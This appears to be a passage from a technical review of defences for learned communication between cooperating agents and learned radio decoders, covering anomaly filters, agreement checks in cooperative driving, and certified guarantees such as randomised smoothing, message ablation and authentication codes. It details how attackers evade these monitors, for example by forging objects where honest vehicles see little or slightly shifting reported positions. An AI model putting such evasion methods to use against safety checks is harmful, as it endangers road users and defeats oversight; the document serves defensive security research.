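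Suppose honest messages contain 16 numbers that each follow a standard bell curve, and a filter rejects the 1% of messages with the largest Euclidean norm. If the agents relearn their messages and every number is scaled up by 25%, the messages may mean the same as before, but the filter now rejects about 20% of them. The 1% false-alarm rate no longer holds, so the defence is incomplete even if attackers have learned nothing new.

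In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) observed this kind of failure in a game where agents cooperate to cover a map. Their baseline filter, VAEB, uses a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses data into a probability distribution and reconstructs it from samples) trained on the agents' encoded observations. The filter rejects a message if the Euclidean length of the sample the autoencoder generates exceeds a constant. It is much simpler than Mitchell and colleagues' filter because it doesn't compare neighbours.

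At first, this filter protected the team about as well as Piazza and Behzadan's own defence. They then retrained the honest agents for 6 million steps alongside a self-interested agent that sent misleading messages. The old filter became ineffective and rejected more honest messages than before. Piazza and Behzadan expect Mitchell and colleagues' filter to have the same weakness, but tested only the simpler filter.

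Their own defence checks what agents do. Each agent sends its observation in a readable form, and the receiver uses the team's shared policy to work out a sensible next move for the sender. If the sender's actual move would be much worse for the team, the receiver trusts the sender less. Relearning did not weaken this check, because it doesn't depend on the learned encoding.

The check requires agents to share a policy or have access to one another's, and it needs an outside authority to confirm their positions. It also rated honest agents untrustworthy more often than it rated the dishonest one trustworthy. An attacker that behaved consistently with its false report would pass the check.

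An operator could retrain the filter whenever the agents relearn their messages, but this requires messages that are known to be honest. If a corrupted agent took part in the relearning, the others may already have adapted to it, and the filter would then learn to treat its influence as normal. Relearning does make attacks harder for an outsider. In the vehicle experiments, a perturbation designed on a separately trained substitute lowered AP only from 82.2 to 81.3, but when the attacker intercepted real messages and trained the substitute to imitate them, AP fell to 72.5. Relearning doesn't hinder a corrupted member of the team, because it receives the new encoder along with everyone else.

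### Checking whether neighbours agree

Mitchell and colleagues' filter learns only from truthful messages, but it judges them together. It scores a neighbour as follows.

1. Each agent sends a list of averages and uncertainties that describe its observation, produced by a variational autoencoder.
2. A Gaussian process, a probability model in which values at nearby positions are related, predicts how the messages should vary together given the agents' relative positions.
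3. The receiver considers three explanations for each message. It may be true, it may be a plausible lie that describes some other realistic scene, or it may be an implausible lie that could describe anything.
4. The receiver calculates how well each combination of explanations accounts for all the messages, allowing for some maximum number of liars.
5. A neighbour's confidence score is the total probability of the combinations in which it is truthful. The receiver multiplies the neighbour's message by this score.

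In a simplified case, each message is a single number that follows a standard bell curve, and messages from agents this close together have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the receiver encodes its own observation as 1. If the neighbour also sends 1, that pair of values is 3.7 times as likely to occur if the neighbour is honest as it is if the neighbour is telling a plausible lie. A message of −1 is just as common overall, but paired with the receiver's 1 it is about 3,500 times as likely under a lie. Any message between about 0.3 and 1.9 is still more likely under honesty, so an attacker who knows the model can lie within that range.

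In the first experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide together whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one corrupted agent of each type. The cautious agent stays within the normal range, and the omniscient one trains directly against the detector.

| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
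|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 74.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Limit on each message's size | 72.0 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | not tested |
| Plausibility of each message alone | 74.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 | not tested | 54.0 |
| Agreement between neighbours | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

All three filters stopped the naive agent, whose messages were unusual even on their own. The cautious agent's messages always passed the size limit, but the agreement check caught them because they did not fit its neighbours' messages. The omniscient agent found false messages that fitted well enough to remove about half of the team's advantage over guessing. It was a small network with limited training, so a better search might find more harmful messages.

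The result also depends on how many liars the filter allows for. With eight agents and cautious attackers, accuracy was 71–77% when the filter allowed for at least as many liars as there were, and 52–58% when it allowed for fewer. Certified message ablation, which bases decisions on random subsets of messages, relies on a similar limit.

A second experiment, in which six agents had to cover a map, compared the agreement filter with taking the median of the neighbours' messages. After 58 steps, a fully honest team had covered 72% of the area with no filter, 70% with the agreement filter and 51% with medians. The median did much worse here than among the vehicles, probably because these agents needed information that only one or two of them had. With an omniscient attacker, the team using the agreement filter covered 57%.

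Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a filter that barely hinders honest teams can't reliably catch every attacker, because a capable attacker can make its messages as similar to honest ones as necessary. But a message identical to the honest one does no harm, so they propose judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it. This is a fairer test than asking whether any attack gets past. Judged by that damage, the agreement check did much better than the filters that checked each message alone.

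### Agreement checks in cooperative driving

Most recent work on corrupted agents concerns vehicles. Conferences in computer vision, robotics, AI and security have published four checks since 2023: ROBOSAC, MADE, CP-Guard and CAD. As *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) explains, a vehicle using ROBOSAC searches for a group of teammates that contains no attackers by trying random groups and comparing each joint result with what it detects alone. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) also compares a vehicle's own detections with the joint result.

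Trying many subsets takes time, so Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, instead train a classifier on the difference between the receiver's features and the sender's, using labelled examples of honest and malicious messages. They warn that features from honest and malicious messages have very similar distributions and that changing traffic scenes can cause many false alarms.

These checks also face a deeper difficulty. Vehicles communicate because none of them can see everything, so a useful message often reports something the receiver can't see, as does a well-placed false one. In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an attack that exploits this. The attacker uses the victim's own messages to work out where the victim's view is poor, then concentrates the errors there. The table gives AP in a simulation with two attackers, where a box counts as correct at an overlap ratio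 of 0.5.

| Defence | Ordinary gradient attack | Attack on poorly seen areas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 64.0 |
| CP-Guard | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| GCP | 77.5 | 76.6 |

The vehicle scored 80.5 with honest teammates and 64.1 with its own sensors alone. Against the attack on poorly seen areas, a vehicle using MADE would have done just as well using only its own sensors.

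GCP, the defence that Tao and colleagues propose, gives less weight to disagreements in areas the receiver sees poorly and tracks uncertain objects over several frames. It then applies a normal-only detector to their motion. A network trained on normal traffic tries to reconstruct each track, and a poor reconstruction counts against the sender. Removing this detector lowered the score under the new attack from 76.6 to 69.2.

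The chosen setting caught every attack in a small calibration set, but it allows up to 36% of accusations to be false on average. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could evade the check by moving a false object slowly and realistically.

The same group (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) then tested more precise forgeries in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, where an attacker added or removed one object in the victim's view. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each defence stopped when the attacker did not continue the forgery into later frames.

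| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad changes to the features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add an object | 12 | 18 | 12 | 84 |
| Remove an object | 14 | 21 | 15 | 90 |
| Add an object where honest vehicles see little | 15 | 17 | 13 | 32 |
| Remove an object, with the place chosen the same way | 12 | 21 | 14 | 78 |

The broad attack is the one from *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, with a looser limit on its size. The paper describes the altered messages as indistinguishable from honest ones, but every agreement check detected the attack because it caused errors throughout the scene. The single forgeries changed too little for three of the checks to detect.

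CAD does better because vehicles share maps that mark each patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown. A false object then conflicts with the map from any honest vehicle that can see the spot. But the maps also show the attacker which spots no honest vehicle can see, and exploiting this cut CAD's success against added objects from 84% to 32%. Removing a real object is harder because other vehicles may see it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is limited by how much the honest vehicles can see between them, so an attacker has fewer chances to send false data undetected when more views overlap.

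Detectors also stop more attacks when the false object lasts longer. When it lasted for three further frames, CAD stopped 63% of the attacks instead of 32%, and GCP stopped 42% instead of 13%. GCP had stopped 84.5% of similar forgeries in its designers' 2025 tests, which used different data and a longer history. A detector's success rate in one simulation is therefore a poor guide to its success rate in another.

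*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) aims to extend attacks on poorly verified areas to vehicles whose networks the attacker has never seen or queried. It also proposes a defence, STTrust, which checks for consistency across space and time.

Attackers can also send false data about objects the victim can see, if the change is small. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) argues that false objects in blind areas are often too far away to matter, with errors more than 20 metres from the victim in one example. Its attack instead slightly shifts the reported positions of nearby objects. ROBOSAC matches bounding boxes that overlap, so it treats a small shift as normal.

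For a car 2 metres wide, a check that accepts an overlap ratio of 0.5 would allow a sideways shift of up to 67 centimetres, enough to make a car in the next lane seem to be cutting in. A stricter check would catch smaller shifts but raise more false alarms, because position estimates from honest vehicles are also slightly off.

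## Defences with guarantees: what they cover and what they assume

Designers tested most of these defences against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could overturn the results. A few defences have a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They are the best evidence against the view that no defence at the receiver can be complete. But every proof rests on assumptions, and attackers can look for one that fails in practice.

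### Smooth decoders

If a decoder's output barely changes when its input changes slightly, a weak perturbation does little harm, even if it looks normal. In their comparison of DeepJSCC with classical links, Zhang and colleagues derived their lower bound on attack power from this idea. The bound depends on the decoder's Lipschitz constant G, which is the most the decoder can magnify a change in its input. Let D₀ be the total squared error in the decoded picture without an attack, and D₁ the total squared error with one.

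1. Without an attack, the decoded picture is a distance of √D₀ from the true one.
2. A perturbation of length ‖d‖ moves the decoded picture by at most G‖d‖.
3. By the triangle inequality, √D₁ ≤ √D₀ + G‖d‖.
4. Rearranging and squaring gives ‖d‖² ≥ (√D₁ − √D₀)²/G².

If D₀ = 0.01, D₁ = 0.09 and G = 2, the attacker needs a power of at least (0.3 − 0.1)²/4 = 0.01. These four steps don't require approximating the decoder as locally linear, provided that G is the largest magnification anywhere.

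The bound limits squared error, but a change with a small squared error can still alter what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues count an attack on a small colour picture as successful when the average squared error reaches about 0.03, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by half the brightness range adds only 0.004 to that average, yet it could hide a distant pedestrian.

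### When G is only an estimate

The guarantee depends on an accurate value of G. An engineer can estimate G by testing many pairs of inputs and taking the largest magnification found, but *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this gives only a lower bound. If the tests find 2 and the true value is 4, the attacker in the example needs a power of 0.0025, a quarter of the minimum the designer promised.

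Multiplying the largest magnification of each layer gives an upper bound on the magnification of the whole network, which keeps the guarantee valid. But the layers rarely all reach their maximum on the same input, and *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) describes this product as loose and overly pessimistic. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that finding the exact value is NP-hard even for two layers, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly. For three layers, even getting within a fixed factor of the true value is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). These are worst-case results, and designers can choose networks that are easier to analyse.

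Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* by adding a training penalty on the product of the layers' magnifications. For their largest decoder, the upper bound on G fell from 215.6 to 25.5. Their system sends 3,072 picture values in 256 radio symbols, so we can convert the bound into a PSR. In the table, we assume the attacker wants to raise the average squared error per value from 0.01 to 0.09.

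| Upper bound on G | PSR the attacker needs, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 (the example above) | −9 dB |
| 25.5 (trained with the penalty) | −31 dB |
| 215.6 (ordinary training) | −50 dB |

The penalty made the guarantee about 70 times stronger, but it still covers only perturbations with less than a thousandth of the signal's power. The weakest attacks in the Magmaw radio tests, at −20 dB, had more than ten times the power that the guarantee covers. The true G may be far below 25.5, in which case the decoder is safer than the guarantee shows.

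Training with noise can leave G large, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it keeps G small because noise would otherwise spoil the pictures. Noise pushes a signal in every direction at once, so training on it limits the decoder's average sensitivity, while G depends on the most sensitive direction. On a link with 768 symbols, a decoder could have all its sensitivity in one direction and suffer no more from noise than one whose sensitivity is spread evenly. An attacker who found that direction would need only 1/768 of the power needed against the evenly sensitive decoder. Fallahreyhani and colleagues also warn that a system that resists random disturbances may not resist optimised ones.

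### Why two studies disagree about classical codes

In practice, the DeepJSCC decoders that Zhang and colleagues attacked held up well. At an SNR of 12 dB, spoiling a picture took about 14 times as much power as on a classical link with the same bandwidth. When the two systems instead sent reports on the state of a radio channel, at an SNR of 10 dB, it took about 16 times as much. The attacker in each case knew the whole system and the exact received signal, including its noise.

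Sadeghi and Larsson found the opposite in 2019, but with a perturbation designed for an autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for the classical code itself, a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. Its decoder checks many small groups of bits and passes corrections between the groups. Where groups overlap too much, an error can keep reinforcing itself. The attack concentrates its power on bits in these groups and on bits the receiver already estimates with low confidence.

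A more general attack, which learned by trial and error where to add noise, needed about three times as much power against one version of the classical link. With that attack alone, DeepJSCC would have seemed only 5 times as hard to attack as the classical link, instead of 14. Classical decoders can look stronger than they are because their yes-or-no decisions give an attacker no useful gradients. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) avoids this problem by attacking a smoothed version of the decoder's loss.

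The same caution applies to the DeepJSCC result, since a better search might find a weaker perturbation that works. The two studies also used very different systems. Sadeghi and Larsson sent 4 bits at a time, while the classical link in the 2026 study sent compressed pictures, where a decoding failure can ruin the whole picture. The 14-fold and 16-fold advantages are therefore measurements of particular systems under particular attacks. Only the bound is proven, and it depends on G, which Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't measure.

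### Checking a whole region of signals at once

Le and colleagues also used a three-step method to compute a tighter guarantee that doesn't rely on a single value of G. This guarantee covers a box of possible received signals around one transmission.

1. Allow each part of each symbol to differ from its transmitted value by up to three standard deviations of the noise.
2. Work through the decoder layer by layer, calculating limits that every possible output must stay within.
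3. Compare the final limits with the true picture to get the largest possible average error.

If that error is below a chosen threshold, the decoder is safe for every signal in the box, whether noise or an attacker produced it. Otherwise, the method returns "unknown", because the limits may be wider than the decoder's real range of outputs.

Without the training penalty, the largest decoder's certified limit on the average absolute error was above 1, which is uninformative because brightness values lie between 0 and 1. With the penalty, the limit fell to 0.08. The method can also allow for errors in estimating the channel's phase. Treating each symbol as rotating separately gives a loose limit, because the same rotation affects them all. Describing that rotation with two shared numbers lowered the median limit for the largest decoder from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees,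 this description let Le and colleagues certify 192 cases as safe instead of 19.

They then sent pictures between two inexpensive radios. The worst average error was 0.082, within the certified limit of 0.128. Nobody attacked this link, so the test shows that the model fits an ordinary channel but doesn't show that an attacker would stay inside the box.

Noise alone also pushes most transmissions outside the box. Any one value stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but 256 symbols contain 512 values, and all of them stay inside only about 25% of the time. Covering 99% of transmissions would take a box extending about 4.3 standard deviations on each side, which would raise the certified error. An attacker can also push a few symbols outside the box by concentrating power on them, while keeping the total power low. Even inside the box, an average error of 0.128 is enough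 to turn an eighth of a picture from black to white.

Le and colleagues had to replace one type of layer, which changed picture quality by no more than 0.35 dB. But their largest network has only about 143,000 parameters, and the limits tend to get looser as networks get deeper.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any network, however complicated. The receiver makes many copies of the received signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ and every other answer has a probability of at most p₂. The majority answer then stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

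R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, R is 2.33σ.

The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies before and after a perturbation shifts them. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds are nearly the same, so few votes can change. In the worst case, the boundary between two answers is flat and the shift points straight at it, but the original answer still keeps its majority until the shift reaches R.

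Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, applied this to a network that identifies a signal's modulation. They used 20 noisy copies with σ = 0.001, and the classifier abstained unless the vote was clear enough for 95% confidence. In one example, it labelled 14 copies with the correct modulation and 6 with the attacker's, so it abstained; 15 to 5 would have been enough. In another, it labelled all 20 copies correctly, even though the attack had fooled the undefended classifier.

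This test establishes which answer is the most common, but not how large a perturbation the answer can withstand. Twenty unanimous votes show with 95% confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.86, which gives a radius of about 1.1σ. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence on the same kind of classifier. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ.

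A perturbation of length 3.2σ is very small for a long signal. The classifier's input has 128 samples, or 256 real numbers, so the added noise has a typical length of 16σ. A perturbation of up to 3.2σ therefore has at most 4% of the power of the noise that the receiver adds. To guarantee safety at a PSR of −20 dB, the receiver would have to add noise with a quarter of the signal's power. At −10 dB, it would need two and a half times the signal's power, which would ruin most links. The noise already on the link doesn't help, because the receiver gets only one random draw of it.

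Short codes do much better. With seven values per block, as in O'Shea and Hoydis's autoencoder, noise with about 7% of the signal's power could be enough to certify −10 dB if nearly every noisy copy still decodes to the same message. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits a decoder with 16 messages better than one that reconstructs pictures.

The 2024 study also added a low-pass filter, because its clean signals had most of their energy at low frequencies while two standard attacks spread their energy across a wide range. The filter and the added noise together raised accuracy under those attacks by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. An adaptive attacker could confine the perturbation to the frequencies the filter lets through. The guarantee already covers such perturbations, but filtering before adding the noise doesn't enlarge the certified radius unless the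 filter weakens every frequency.

The tested attacks may also have been too strong for the guarantee to cover. The smallest had a length of 0.005, while the largest radius the guarantee can cover is 0.0032 if σ = 0.001. The paper also calls 0.001 the variance, in which case the limit would be about 0.10. Kim and colleagues also found that training with small amounts of noise improved accuracy at every attack strength they tried, but larger amounts reduced it.

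A smoothed decoder that abstains when the vote is unclear counts as a complete defence within its radius, apart from a small chance of statistical error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of clean signals on which it abstains. It runs the network up to 10,000 times per block, or up to 10 million times a second on a link carrying 1,000 blocks a second.

### Certified message ablation

For messages between agents, the natural attack budget is the number of corrupted senders. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that makes no assumptions about what those senders transmit and needs no detector. During training, each agent learns to act on k randomly chosen messages. In use, it works out an action for every possible group of k messages and combines the results. If the action is a number,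 such as a speed, it takes the median.

Suppose 3 of 30 agents are attackers. Each honest agent receives 29 messages, 26 of them honest. If k = 5, there are 118,755 possible groups, and 65,780 of these (55%) contain no attacker. Since more than half of the groups are clean, the median must lie between the lowest and highest actions computed from clean groups, whatever the attackers send. With k = 6, only 48% of the groups are clean and the guarantee no longer holds.

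When the agent chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. The attackers can influence at most 52,975 groups, so any action with more votes than that has a vote from at least one clean group. The agent can check at every step whether the chosen action has more than 52,975 votes.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent takes the action it would have chosen without an attack. If 90% of the clean groups vote to brake and 10% vote to turn, the attackers can all vote to turn and win by a small margin. Likewise, they can move a median to about the 10th or 90th percentile of the clean groups' suggestions. The defence works best when honest messages agree closely.

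The defence can also suppress a true warning, which is a serious drawback in cooperative driving. If only one agent has seen a pedestrian, its message appears in 17% of the groups, and the other 83% can outvote them. A larger k would help, but the guarantee would then hold against fewer attackers.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on gathering food, managing stock and recognising handwritten digits, with 9 or 10 agents and k = 2. In the first two tasks, defended agents facing one or two attackers did about as well as agents facing none. With three attackers, which is more than the guarantee covers, they still did better than undefended agents or agents trained against attacks. Undefended agents under strong attack sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

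Considering all 118,755 groups for every action would often be too slow, so an agent can instead pick 1,000 at random. The chance that most of those 1,000 are clean is 99.97% for each decision, but over 200 decisions, the chance that at least one is unprotected rises to about 6%.

An attacker would try to exceed the limit on corrupted messages by taking over more agents or posing as several. Honest agents can also cause the system to exceed it if they pass on what they hear, because their messages may then contain false information. If a detector correctly removes one of the three attackers, k can rise from 5 to 8, as Sun and colleagues point out. But if it removes an honest agent by mistake and k still rises to 8, only 35% of the groups are clean and the guarantee is lost.

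### Authentication codes

The strongest guarantee against outsiders comes from ordinary cryptography. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short tag from the message's bits. The receiver recomputes the tag from the bits it decoded and rejects the message if the tags differ. Changing even one bit makes the old tag invalid, and an attacker without the key has to guess the new tag. With a 128-bit tag, the chance of guessing correctly is about 3 in 10³⁹. A counter in the message also stops an attacker from replaying an old message.

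This check doesn't depend on whether the received signal looks normal, so imitating normal signals doesn't help the attacker. It also works on any learned link that carries bits. A tag on every 4-bit message of a (7,4) autoencoder would be far too long, but one tag for 1,000 messages adds only 32 blocks. If noise alone causes one misread in 100,000 blocks, the false-alarm rate is about 1% of batches. The check is a complete defence against outsiders who try to get the receiver to accept a false message, but they can still stop communication by spoiling one block in every batch.

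A DeepJSCC link can't use this check directly, because its symbols always arrive slightly changed and the check rejects any change. Rounding the received values doesn't solve the problem. If each of 512 values has an independent 1% chance of being rounded to the wrong value, the receiver recovers all of them correctly only 0.6% of the time, so it would reject nearly every genuine picture. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) describes a version of DeepJSCC that sends only a fixed set of symbols, as digital links do. That makes exact recovery easier, but the receiver still needs an error-correcting code strong enough to remove every error. The link would then lose DeepJSCC's gradual degradation as noise increases.

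A noise-tolerant scheme authenticates a rough description of the picture instead of its exact values. Suppose the sender calculates a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when the picture changes little, and sends it over an authenticated digital link. The receiver calculates the fingerprint of the decoded picture and compares the two. If noise flips each fingerprint bit with 5% probability, the receiver has to accept up to 8 differences to keep false alarms below 1%. An unrelated picture would pass about 3 times in 10 billion, but an edit that changed only three or four bits would usually pass. The scheme stops an attacker from replacing the picture, but not from making small changes to it.

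Adding a faint secret waveform to the signal achieves less. The attacker's perturbation doesn't remove the waveform, so the receiver can confirm that the real sender is transmitting but not that the message is intact. To verify the message as well, the waveform must depend on it, as the noise pattern in Graves and colleagues' keyless scheme does. Encryption alone doesn't protect the message either, as Magmaw's attack on an encrypted image link showed.

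Authentication codes cannot stop a corrupted sender, because that sender has a valid key and can calculate a correct tag for a false message. Sun and colleagues note that encryption has the same weakness, since an attacker can hack an agent and change its messages before it sends them. Authentication does stop one corrupted agent from posing as several, provided each agent has its own key. This complements message ablation by making its assumed limit on the number of attackers more realistic.

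### The guarantees compared

The table shows what each guarantee covers and where an attacker could get around it.

| Guarantee | Attack budget | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth decoder: the error stays below a chosen level | Total perturbation power, about −31 dB for the best certified decoder in the example | Training that limits G | The true G is unknown; small edits can change the meaning |
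| Verified decoder: the average error stays below a certified limit | Every value within three standard deviations of the noise, plus a small phase error | A small network and special training | Noise or concentrated power can leave the box |
| Randomised smoothing: the answer stays the same | Perturbation length up to 3.2σ with 10,000 copies | Added noise and 10,000 runs per block | Stronger perturbations, especially on long signals |
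| Message ablation: the action stays within the range that honest groups suggest | Any change to 3 of 29 messages when k = 5 | Many runs per decision, each using few messages | More attackers; warnings from a single honest agent |
| Authentication code: the receiver rejects altered bits | Any change by an outsider without the key | A shared key, a tag and exact recovery of the bits | Corrupted senders, analogue symbols and jamming |
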